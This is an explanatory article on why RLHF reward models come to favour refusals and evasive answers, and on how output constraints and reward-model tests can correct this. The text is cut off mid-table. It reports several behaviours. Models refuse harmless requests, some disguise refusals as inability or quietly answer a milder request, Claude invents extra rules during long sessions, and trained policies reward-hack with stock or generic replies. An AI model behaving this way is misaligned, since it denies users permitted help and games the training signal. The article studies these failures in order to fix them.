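# Correcting reward models that favour refusals and evasive answers with explicit constraints on outputs

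## Reward models, refusals and output constraints

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on preferences (records of which of two responses a person or another AI system picked) and then use its scores to train a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known when ChatGPT was released in 2022.

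Some reward models give high scores to unhelpful responses, such as refusals of harmless requests, vague replies and occasionally empty ones. Training on these scores produces a chatbot that refuses or hedges more than its developers wanted. The most famous cases date from 2023. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, asked how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, declined on the ground that harming processes or other living beings is wrong. Lambert (2026) recounts the episode in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noting that deployment settings such as the system prompt also contributed and that refusals of this kind have since become less prominent.

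Output constraints are one way to correct a reward model that favours refusals and evasive answers. They are written rules about what a response must or must not contain, enforced with a filter, a penalty, a gate or a limit on the average violation.

### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect preference pairs, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model against the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022, using about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Current methods have many more stages, and some replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics. Open-ended questions have no such program, so developers still use learned reward models for them.

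The first step is comparison. Suppose the prompt is "Which household cleaning products must never be mixed?" and there are four candidate replies:

- (A) A full answer with safety advice: never mix bleach with ammonia, or with acids such as vinegar and many toilet cleaners, because the mixtures give off toxic gas; if it happens, leave the room and get fresh air.
- (B) General advice to read the label on each product.
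- (C) A polite refusal, with an apology and a statement that the assistant cannot help with combining chemicals.
- (D) An off-topic remark about how pleasant a tidy kitchen is.

Reply A is clearly the best. The person asking wants to avoid an accident, and a refusal leaves them no safer. A careless rater might still rank C above A, because A mentions toxic gas and makes several claims that need checking, while C is courteous and makes no claims about chemistry that could be wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists conditions under which raters make such mistakes. Under time pressure, they may rely on superficial features. When a response has both strengths and weaknesses, they judge it on whichever dimension is salient. Different raters also interpret guideline words such as "harmless" differently.

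A language model used as a rater can err in the same direction. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that such models rate refusals on ethical or safety grounds significantly more favourably than human users do. The gap did not appear for refusals that cite a technical limit, such as missing real-time data. If Reply C gives danger as its reason, it is the kind of refusal these models favour.

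The second step turns the comparisons into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

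If C scores 2 and A scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks C over A is $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over all pairs, where $y_c is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected, so each label that ranks C above A raises C's score relative to A's.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. If a refusal scores 2, that means only that it should beat a response that scored 1 on the same prompt, not that it is good. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also points out that the labels show which response won but not why. If raters chose refusals because certain requests were dangerous, a reward model can learn to favour the apologetic tone without learning to recognise the danger.

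In the third step the language model in training, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

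Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which it started. The second term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. It measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. Lambert shows that the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

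That form shows how a scoring error grows. In an invented example, the starting model gives reply A 60% of the time, B 25%, C (a refusal) 10% and D 5%, and the reward model scores them 1, 0.5, 2 and −1. Refusals rise from 10% to 26% with $\beta = 1$, to 52% with $\beta = 0.5$, and to about 90% with $\beta = 0.25$. The KL penalty makes the shift smaller but doesn't change its direction, and it gives the least protection when the starting model already refuses fairly often. If that model had refused once in a thousand times, the same scores with $\beta = 0.5$ would have raised refusals to only about 1%.

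*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the starting model produces the over-scored reply 2% of the time. The reward correlates positively with quality across ordinary samples because it ranks the two common replies correctly. The error becomes visible only after training has made the over-scored reply common.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. Faults in the labels can still affect the policy.

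### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training against a reward model keeps raising the reward score while real quality stalls or falls. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it was trained on. An over-optimised policy still scores well on new examples, but the score no longer matches what users want.

The standard demonstration of reward model overoptimisation is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they trained policies against a small model, the policies' scores from that model kept rising after their scores from the large model had peaked and begun to fall.

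Training can produce non-answers even when nothing in the reward favours refusing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a crude hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072, almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, so responses grew until the limit cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself; a rerun with a longer limit would settle that. This was a single small experiment with a deliberately bad reward.

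A flawed reward does not always produce a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. This reward still ranks every response correctly, so it does no damage. Errors do harm when they fall on the responses that training favours, as happens when a reward model scores refusals too highly.

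### Kinds of unhelpful response

"Unhelpful" covers several different things, and a rule written against one of them can easily miss the others.

| Kind | What it is | In reply to the cleaning question |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Says it will not or cannot do what the user asked | Reply C |
| Evasive answer | Avoids the question without openly refusing or explaining why | "Safety matters, and every home is different." |
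| Non-answer | Has no useful content for the request: empty, off-topic or stock text | Reply D, or a blank |
| Partial compliance | Gives general, non-actionable help without the specific details | Reply B |
| Honest "I don't know" | States a real gap in the model's knowledge | "I don't know what is in that brand's new descaler." |

Whether a refusal is a fault depends on the request. Reply C is a needless refusal because the question should have been answered, but the same reply would be right for someone who wanted to gas a neighbour.

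The wording of a response is a poor guide to whether it does what was asked. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,200 responses from 16 models to harmful prompts by what each response delivered, because a response can announce a refusal and then provide what was requested, or appear to comply and then withhold it. A program that searches for "I'm sorry" gets both cases wrong. They also recorded the reason given (none, inability, the provider's policy, or ethics) and whether the refusal was explicit. Some responses replace the request with a milder one without saying so and answer that instead, which counts as evasion in the table. The categories can be applied consistently. Two human coders agreed on the degree of compliance and the reason in all 100 test cases, and a language model matched the agreed compliance labels in 95 of them.

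Partial compliance is harder to define. Li and colleagues require the response to do a recognisable part of the task. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a response that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, which is close to evasion. In practice, a response partially complies if it gives the user something useful, and reply B narrowly meets that test.

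In their study, 480 people judged responses to ambiguous requests, and partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The reward models in the study often ranked partial compliance last. User approval alone cannot determine the right response, because participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone with malicious motives. The cleaning question has no such conflict, and B is a worse answer than A.

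An "I don't know" is honest only if the model could not have answered, though a refusal that falsely claims inability may use the same words. Warnings about bleach and ammonia are common in public text, so a capable model that replied "I don't know" to the cleaning question would be evading it.

### Faulty labels and faulty reward models

When a reward model scores C above A, the first step is to check which one the raters chose. If they chose C, the labels are wrong and the reward model has learned them correctly. If they chose A, or never saw a comparable pair, the reward model is at fault. Relabelling the old pairs fixes the first problem but does little for the second, because the labels were already right or did not exist.

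In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and compared reward models' preferences with those of a human majority. On average, the features had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36). For vague answers, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

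The training labels also contributed to the problem. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Training can amplify a modest bias in the labels, so biased labels and a more strongly biased model often occur together.

A reward model can also have a bias that was never in its labels. Reward models are usually built from ordinary language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can inherit biases from them. The paper compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to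 versions of "Freedom". The study concerns values, not refusals, but a reward model built on a chatbot that refuses readily could plausibly inherit that habit in the same way.

Faulty labels do not always favour caution. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva found that users of LMArena, a site where the public votes between anonymous chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. Correcting this dataset to penalise refusals further would have made the bias worse.

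### Where a constraint can act

An output constraint can enter at six points, from the collection of labels to the finished policy:

- Instructions to raters can state that a refusal of a harmless question ranks below any correct answer.
- A filter on samples discards responses that break the rule before the policy learns from them.
- A penalty or bonus lowers or raises the reward when a grader, meaning a language model or program that checks a stated condition, finds that the response breaks or meets the rule.
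- A gate withholds the reward unless the response meets the condition, however well it scores otherwise.
- A limit on average cost tolerates single violations but keeps their average, such as the share of harmless questions refused, under a ceiling.
- A check after training tests the finished policy on new prompts and can stop its release.

A developer can also constrain the reward model itself. The reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* scores responses against a written list of weighted criteria. The researchers fitted it to AI preferences guided by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, received a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers then fitted a second version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable behaviours could not have positive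 ones. The size of each weight still depended on the data.

Most of these methods are limited by the accuracy of the grader. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three language models to grade translations and summaries. The graders agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals (a kappa of 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement) and fairly well on which carried needless disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). They agreed only coarsely on the quality of the work, and the researchers dropped that measure. A rule against refusing is thus much easier to enforce than a rule requiring a good answer, and a policy can satisfy the first rule with a reply like B or D.

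## Why reward models come to favour refusals

Reward models mostly learn to favour refusals from safety data, the comparisons that developers collect to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Developers need this data because a model trained only on helpfulness preferences (a helpful-only model) will also help with many harmful requests. But safety training has three documented problems: refusing is an easy way to score well on safety, the data can contain too few examples of bad refusals, and many rewards penalise a harmful answer more heavily than a needless refusal.

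### A refusal is easy to learn and hard to beat

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many of Anthropic's early RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or professional help.

The researchers traced this to how they had collected their data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with text tasks and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The reward model then learned to score the less harmful reply higher. Choosing the more harmful reply was a good way to explore the model's weaknesses, but it made conversations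 more harmful as they went on. After the first turn, the data didn't show what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like.

Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they call a "hostage negotiator". Without examples of such replies, the least harmful reply was usually a plain refusal. Refusing only requires a policy to recognise harmful requests, which is easier to learn than helping with every kind of task. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because it is hard to be less harmful than "I can't answer that."

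The policy's scores fit this explanation. Its responses to prompts meant to provoke harm scored near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its responses to ordinary requests scored in the middle. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, though traces of the behaviour remained. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. In early attempts at something similar, people found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and pick the least harmful reply at the same time, and they made mistakes.

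A second experiment in the same paper shows how strongly the two kinds of data conflict. The researchers trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, with 42,000 comparisons in each. A reward model trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about helpfulness would pick the preferred reply out of two about 50% of the time, so the harmlessness-only model's much lower score means that it systematically preferred the replies that people found less helpful.

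Mixing the data largely solved this problem, especially for large reward models. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of prompt and then score the reply accordingly, and that larger models are better at the first step.

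Newer training methods have the same weakness. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason before answering. On harmful prompts, the reward for the final answer was one minus the highest harmfulness score from a moderation tool. A curt refusal scores close to the maximum of 1, so a thoughtful explanation can score barely higher. The safety of the final answer levelled off early during training. To keep the model from collapsing into strict refusals, they mixed in harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.

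The learning algorithm can make it harder for a policy to move beyond refusing. Kim and Kumar used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Training makes response $i$ more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the policy learns nothing from that group. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that GRPO gets a useful safety contrast only from groups that contain both safe and unsafe responses. Once a policy refuses every harmful prompt, a reward that only checks safety no longer distinguishes a helpful explanation from a stock refusal.

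The same thing can happen on harmless prompts. If a policy refuses a harmless prompt 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight responses will include an answer ($1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$). In the other 92%, the policy can learn at most which refusal scores best. A developer who corrects the reward at that stage may therefore see little change for some time, even if the new reward strongly favours answering.

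### Too few bad refusals in the data

OpenAI had a more extreme failure with a different cause. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a baseline model on human safety labels to compare with their own method, which adds written rules to the reward. After the first run, the baseline had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation set.

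Experienced annotators with detailed guidelines sampled four replies to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. If the prompt called for a refusal, a brief and polite one earned 7, a wordy one earned less, and a reply with disallowed content earned 1. The instructions asked for varied replies but did not specify how often the replies to a harmless prompt should include a refusal, and only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their replies. The training set contained equal numbers of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer (2,679 of each), so it had about three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

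The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of such an imbalance. Suppose each example is a single comparison and the reward model cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Refusals then win three comparisons out of four, and the reward model fits the labels best by giving every refusal a bonus $b$ with $\sigma(b) = 3/4$, so $b = \log 3$, or about 1.1 points. A real reward model can partly distinguish the prompts, so its bonus on harmless prompts should be smaller, but a good answer still has to overcome it. In OpenAI's case, refusals of harmless prompts scored almost as high as helpful answers.

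The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The other 99% did not correct the fault, presumably because they contained no requests for unsafe content and gave annotators few chances to mark down a refusal. A developer who looks only at the overall mix of data could easily miss this kind of imbalance.

To fix this, the researchers wrote a list of about 50 refusals and, for every harmless prompt, replaced one of the imperfect replies with a refusal from the list. This gave the reward model a bad refusal to compare with a good answer. They trained a second model on the corrected data, and unlike the first, it did not refuse everything.

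The corrected model was still more cautious than the helpful-only model. When researchers on the team judged the responses themselves, they found that it had answered 84.7% of the prompts it should have answered, compared with 98.1% for the helpful-only model. All its responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 93.6% of the helpful-only model's. Adding bad refusals therefore stopped the blanket refusals but left a substantial number of needless ones.

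The corrected model's needless refusals were probably mostly on borderline messages from real users, which an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe but the researchers considered fine to answer. About 70% of the prompts that should have been answered came from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process. The model answered 95.5% of these, and the borderline messages made up the other 30% or so of the prompts. A developer who tested only on XSTest would have thought the model much less cautious than it was.

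Gaps in the instructions can also lead annotators to reward a stock reply. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred responses that answered self-harm requests with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

Nobody knows how common these gaps are. *Cannot or Should Not* (2024) notes that developers keep most of their preference datasets private, so outsiders know little about their contents. OpenAI's account is valuable mainly because it gives the cause of a failure and the fix for it, and other developers may have had the same failure without publishing it.

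### Unequal payoffs

Even with accurate labels, refusing can have a higher expected reward than answering. Someone who asks which cleaning products never to mix almost always wants to avoid an accident, but could want to make toxic gas. The policy has to choose a response without information about the person's intent.

Let $p$ be the probability that a prompt is risky, given everything the policy can tell from it. Let $G$ be the reward gained by refusing instead of answering if the prompt is risky, and $L$ the reward lost by refusing if it is harmless. Refusing has the higher expected reward when

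$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > p^* = \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If the two mistakes carry the same penalty, the threshold $p^*$ is one half. If the penalty for a harmful answer is twice that for a needless refusal, the threshold falls to one third. If it is nine times as large, the threshold is one tenth, and the policy does best by refusing prompts that are 89% likely to be harmless.

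A developer may choose a low threshold because some harmful answers are much worse than a needless refusal, but a low threshold that nobody chose is a fault. OpenAI's first reward model is a likely example, because it scored refusals and answers almost the same on harmless prompts, which makes $L$ very small. If $L$ were 0.1 and $G$ were 3, refusing would give a higher expected reward whenever the risk exceeded about 3%. This could explain how nearly equal scores led to a policy that refused everything. Mu and colleagues say only that the nearly equal scores made the reward easier to exploit.

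In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on several rewards. The models had to answer a question about an image, or refuse if the request was risky. The rewards were fixed rules, not learned reward models, so their scores are known exactly, and the paper lists them in full. A program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unable to".

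R1 scores only whether the response refuses. R2 uses smaller scores and adds a term for sharing words with a reference reply. Their scores for refusing and answering are:

| Type of prompt | R1, refuse | R1, answer | R2, refuse | R2, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Under R1, $G$ is 6 and $L$ is 3, so refusing has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above 1/3. Under R2, leaving out the word-matching term, $G$ is 4.5 and $L$ is 2.5, which puts the threshold at about 0.36. (R2 halves these scores before adding the other terms, but that does not change their ratio.) The two differ more in the bottom row, where "ambiguous" means low or medium risk. R1 gives 1.5 points more for refusing these prompts than for answering them, while R2 gives 0.7 more for answering, or 0.35 after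 halving. The reference reply for an ambiguous prompt was an answer with a short safety note, so R1 rewarded the opposite of what the researchers considered a good response. They designed it that way to study the effect.

R1 is also close to the point where refusing everything earns more than answering everything. The training set without ambiguous prompts contained 415 harmless and 234 risky prompts, so 36% were risky. A policy that ignored the prompt would earn an average of 0.12 by always refusing and −0.12 by always answering. Elsewhere, the paper describes the mix as 70% harmless and 30% risky, in which case always answering would earn more. A small change in the mix can therefore determine whether a policy that has not yet learned to tell the prompts apart does better by refusing them all.

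Both rewards also deduct 0.01 for each word. A 10-word refusal loses 0.1 and a 100-word answer loses 1.0, so the refusal gains an advantage of 0.9 on every prompt. This lowers the threshold under R1 from 0.33 to 0.23. Under R2 the threshold would fall to 0.10 if there were no word-matching term. That term adds $3\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the share of the reference reply's words that appear in the response. If an answer to a harmless prompt contains 36% of those words and a refusal contains 4%, the answer gets 1.2 points more from this term, which outweighs its length penalty. A length penalty is an ordinary way to discourage padding, but a developer who adds one should check how it affects refusals.

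The trained models behaved much as these payoffs would suggest. A larger model not used in this training judged whether each response was "reward hacking", which covered needless refusals, stock refusals and generic or irrelevant replies. The figures below are the percentages of responses it judged to be reward hacking.

| Model size (parameters) | R1 | R2 | R2, with ambiguous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
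| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 30.6 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 15.8 |

Adding ambiguous prompts to the training and test sets also made the R1 models worse, raising the figure to 48.1% for the smallest model and 39.3% for the next smallest. The judge also scored each response from 0 to 10. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, training with R1 lowered the average score by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest. Training with R2 raised the average at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but it still made 26.4% of the largest model's responses worse, compared with 54.9% for R1.

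Some of these failures could have been present before reinforcement learning. To check, Yao and colleagues examined only cases where the training reward scored the new response above the old one. In several of their settings, reward hacking was more common among these cases than overall, so the increases in reward went disproportionately to bad responses.

The first two columns of figures come from models trained and tested without any ambiguous prompts. R2 still cut reward hacking from 42.6% to 25.5% in the smallest of these models, so the results do not show that its score for ambiguous prompts was the main reason it worked better. Since the two thresholds are almost equal, the word-matching term probably accounts for most of that reduction. It rewards a good answer to a harmless question for more than not being a refusal. This suggests that rewarding useful content may matter as much as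 changing the penalty for refusing.

Larger models did better under both rewards, which also fits the threshold formula. A policy that identifies risky prompts perfectly has a $p$ of 0 or 1 every time, so it never refuses needlessly, wherever the threshold lies between them. The threshold matters only for prompts with intermediate values of $p$, which are presumably less common with larger models. But a better model cannot fix a reward that favours refusing prompts the model correctly identifies as ambiguous.

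Yao and colleagues also tried a reward with no threshold. Regardless of the prompt, it gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. The algorithm still affected the outcome. GRPO led to reward hacking in 48% to 53% of responses, depending on model size, while RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others, led to 67% to 68%. Yao and colleagues think models trained with GRPO were slower to exploit the reward because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which reduces the effect of extreme ones. These experiments used a single family of models and a model as the judge, so the exact percentages may not hold for other systems.

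Letting a model reason before it answers often does little to help it work out whether a prompt is risky. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and found that their reasoning rarely explored a harmful interpretation. When it did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too. They describe the reasoning as often being a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) gives an example in which two models' reasoning about a harmless question on terminating processes began with the same mistaken statement that the question was unsafe. The model with standard RLHF training then refused, while the one trained to recover from bad reasoning suggested Ctrl+C and a task manager.

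If models differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing, those that refuse more harmful prompts should also refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found this pattern across the models it tested, with a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two kinds of refusal. The Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98% to 99% but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline prompts. Needless refusals were most common on prompts about hate and discrimination (16.3% on average) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%), and much rarer on those about illegal activities (3.3%). The correlation doesn't establish why a model tends to refuse, and a reward model is only one possible source of that tendency.

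### Refusals with other causes

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, can cause needless refusals even without a reward model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a mixture that included toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. After this training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted more than 90% of attacks, but the fine-tuned models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. Early in training, the probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10%. Reinforcement learning can then make needless refusals more frequent.

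*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models learn to associate refusals with harmless parts of harmful training prompts. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" appear in both dangerous requests and everyday database work. A model trained on them mainly alongside refusals may refuse a harmless database question.

The wording of the example refusals also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock statement ("I can't help with that") from the reason for declining. In one comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained on examples with only the reason, 58% with only the stock statement, and 52% with both. In all three versions, it complied with at most 6% of the harmful prompts. Rewriting the supervised examples may therefore remove many needless refusals without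 changing the reward.

Filters outside the model are another source of refusals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that passed some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's system card, separate classifiers trigger the switch for cybersecurity requests. One filter mistakenly flagged the question "What is protein?" the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Retraining the reward model would not fix such an error. A developer can check whether a filter is responsible by sending the same prompt to the model with the filters turned off.

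A model can also become too cautious during a single task. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in long sessions Claude may make up extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic found this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. As a temporary remedy, it advises users to ask Claude to review the rules it has made up and drop those it no longer needs. A test that uses only single questions would miss this behaviour.

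Lambert argues that it is inaccurate to blame RLHF methods for needless refusals, because developers' guidelines for the data determined how the methods balanced safety against other abilities. Lambert adds that researchers still do not know which errors in training cause which failures. The reward model may fit the preferences poorly, it may overfit, or the reinforcement learning may go wrong. The usual remedy is to change the training data. OpenAI's two runs support Lambert's argument, since the researchers stopped the blanket refusals by replacing one reply for each harmless prompt and training again with the same method.

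## Testing a reward model for a bias towards refusing

Before any reinforcement learning, a developer can test a reward model for a bias towards refusing by comparing the scores it gives to good answers and to refusals of the same prompts. The test takes little compute because it requires no policy training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report that scoring their benchmark of 1,865 prompts takes about 8 minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters.

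### Building the test set

The test needs three groups of prompts: some that the model should answer, some that it should refuse, and some that are ambiguous. The first group should include borderline messages from real users as well as XSTest's questions, because XSTest made OpenAI's corrected model look less cautious than it was.

Zheng and colleagues built QueryShift, a set of ambiguous prompts that pairs each question with a harmless motive and a malicious one. For example, one question asks for interesting experiments with household chemicals, and the person asking is either a science teacher planning a lesson or someone who wants to cause a dangerous reaction. The researchers kept a question only if at least five of six annotators agreed on its motives. Only 45 of 280 questions passed, so a developer building a similar set should expect to discard many drafts.

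Each prompt then needs a range of replies. Zheng and colleagues used five strategies, illustrated here with the cleaning question.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | "Never mix bleach with ammonia or with acids such as vinegar. The mixtures give off toxic gas." |
| Partial compliance | "Some cleaners react badly together, so it is best to use one at a time." |
| Redirection | "I can't discuss combining chemicals, but I can suggest how to store cleaners safely." |
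| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because combining chemicals could injure someone." |
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |

It is worth adding an evasive answer and an off-topic reply, because a reward model that ranks refusals correctly can still overrate those.

The replies should have similar length and tone, because otherwise a refusal might score higher for being shorter or more polite. The developer can compare a direct refusal, which is naturally short, with a one-sentence answer, and a long, courteous refusal with a long answer. If the refusal scores higher in both comparisons, length is probably not the reason.

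The replies should also come from several language models or human writers, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their base model's family.

### Counting the errors

The reward model makes an error when it scores a refusal above a good answer to a prompt that should be answered, or full compliance above a refusal on a prompt that should be refused. For ambiguous prompts, the developer has to write down the desired order of the responses before looking at the scores. The error rate for each kind of prompt needs to be reported separately. A reward model that always prefers refusals is wrong on every harmless prompt and right on every harmful one, so averaging the two error rates gives 50% and hides the bias.

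Raw scores are enough to rank the replies to one prompt. Comparing scores across reward models requires normalising them, because one model's scores may run from −2 to 2 and another's from −30 to 30. The usual method is to subtract each model's average score over the test set and divide by the standard deviation of its scores.

The size of an error also matters. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, if a refusal outscores an answer by $\Delta$, the odds of refusing instead of answering are multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 0.1 raises those odds by 22%, while a margin of 2 multiplies them by about 55. $\Delta$ must be calculated from the raw scores, since $\beta$ applies to that scale.

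A small test set cannot reliably distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one. Suppose a developer wants to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, for example before and after a correction. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each reward model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 431$$

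pairs. With only 100 pairs, the test would detect the difference about a quarter of the time. Each pair should come from a different prompt, because several replies to one prompt tend to produce the same error. The calculation also applies to each group of prompts separately, so 431 pairs spread over all three groups would be too few. It assumes a separate set of pairs for each reward model. Scoring both models on the same pairs usually reduces the number required.

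### User preferences and reward models

One possible standard for ambiguous prompts is what users prefer. Zheng and colleagues studied these preferences with 480 participants in the United States. Each participant used four chatbots and asked each one two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive, which gave 3,840 ratings. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Some participants received full answers to the harmless requests and refusals of the malicious ones, and the others received the reverse. The researchers here counted every strategy except full compliance as a refusal.

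The table shows how far each strategy's ratings differed from those for full compliance, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | +1.11 |
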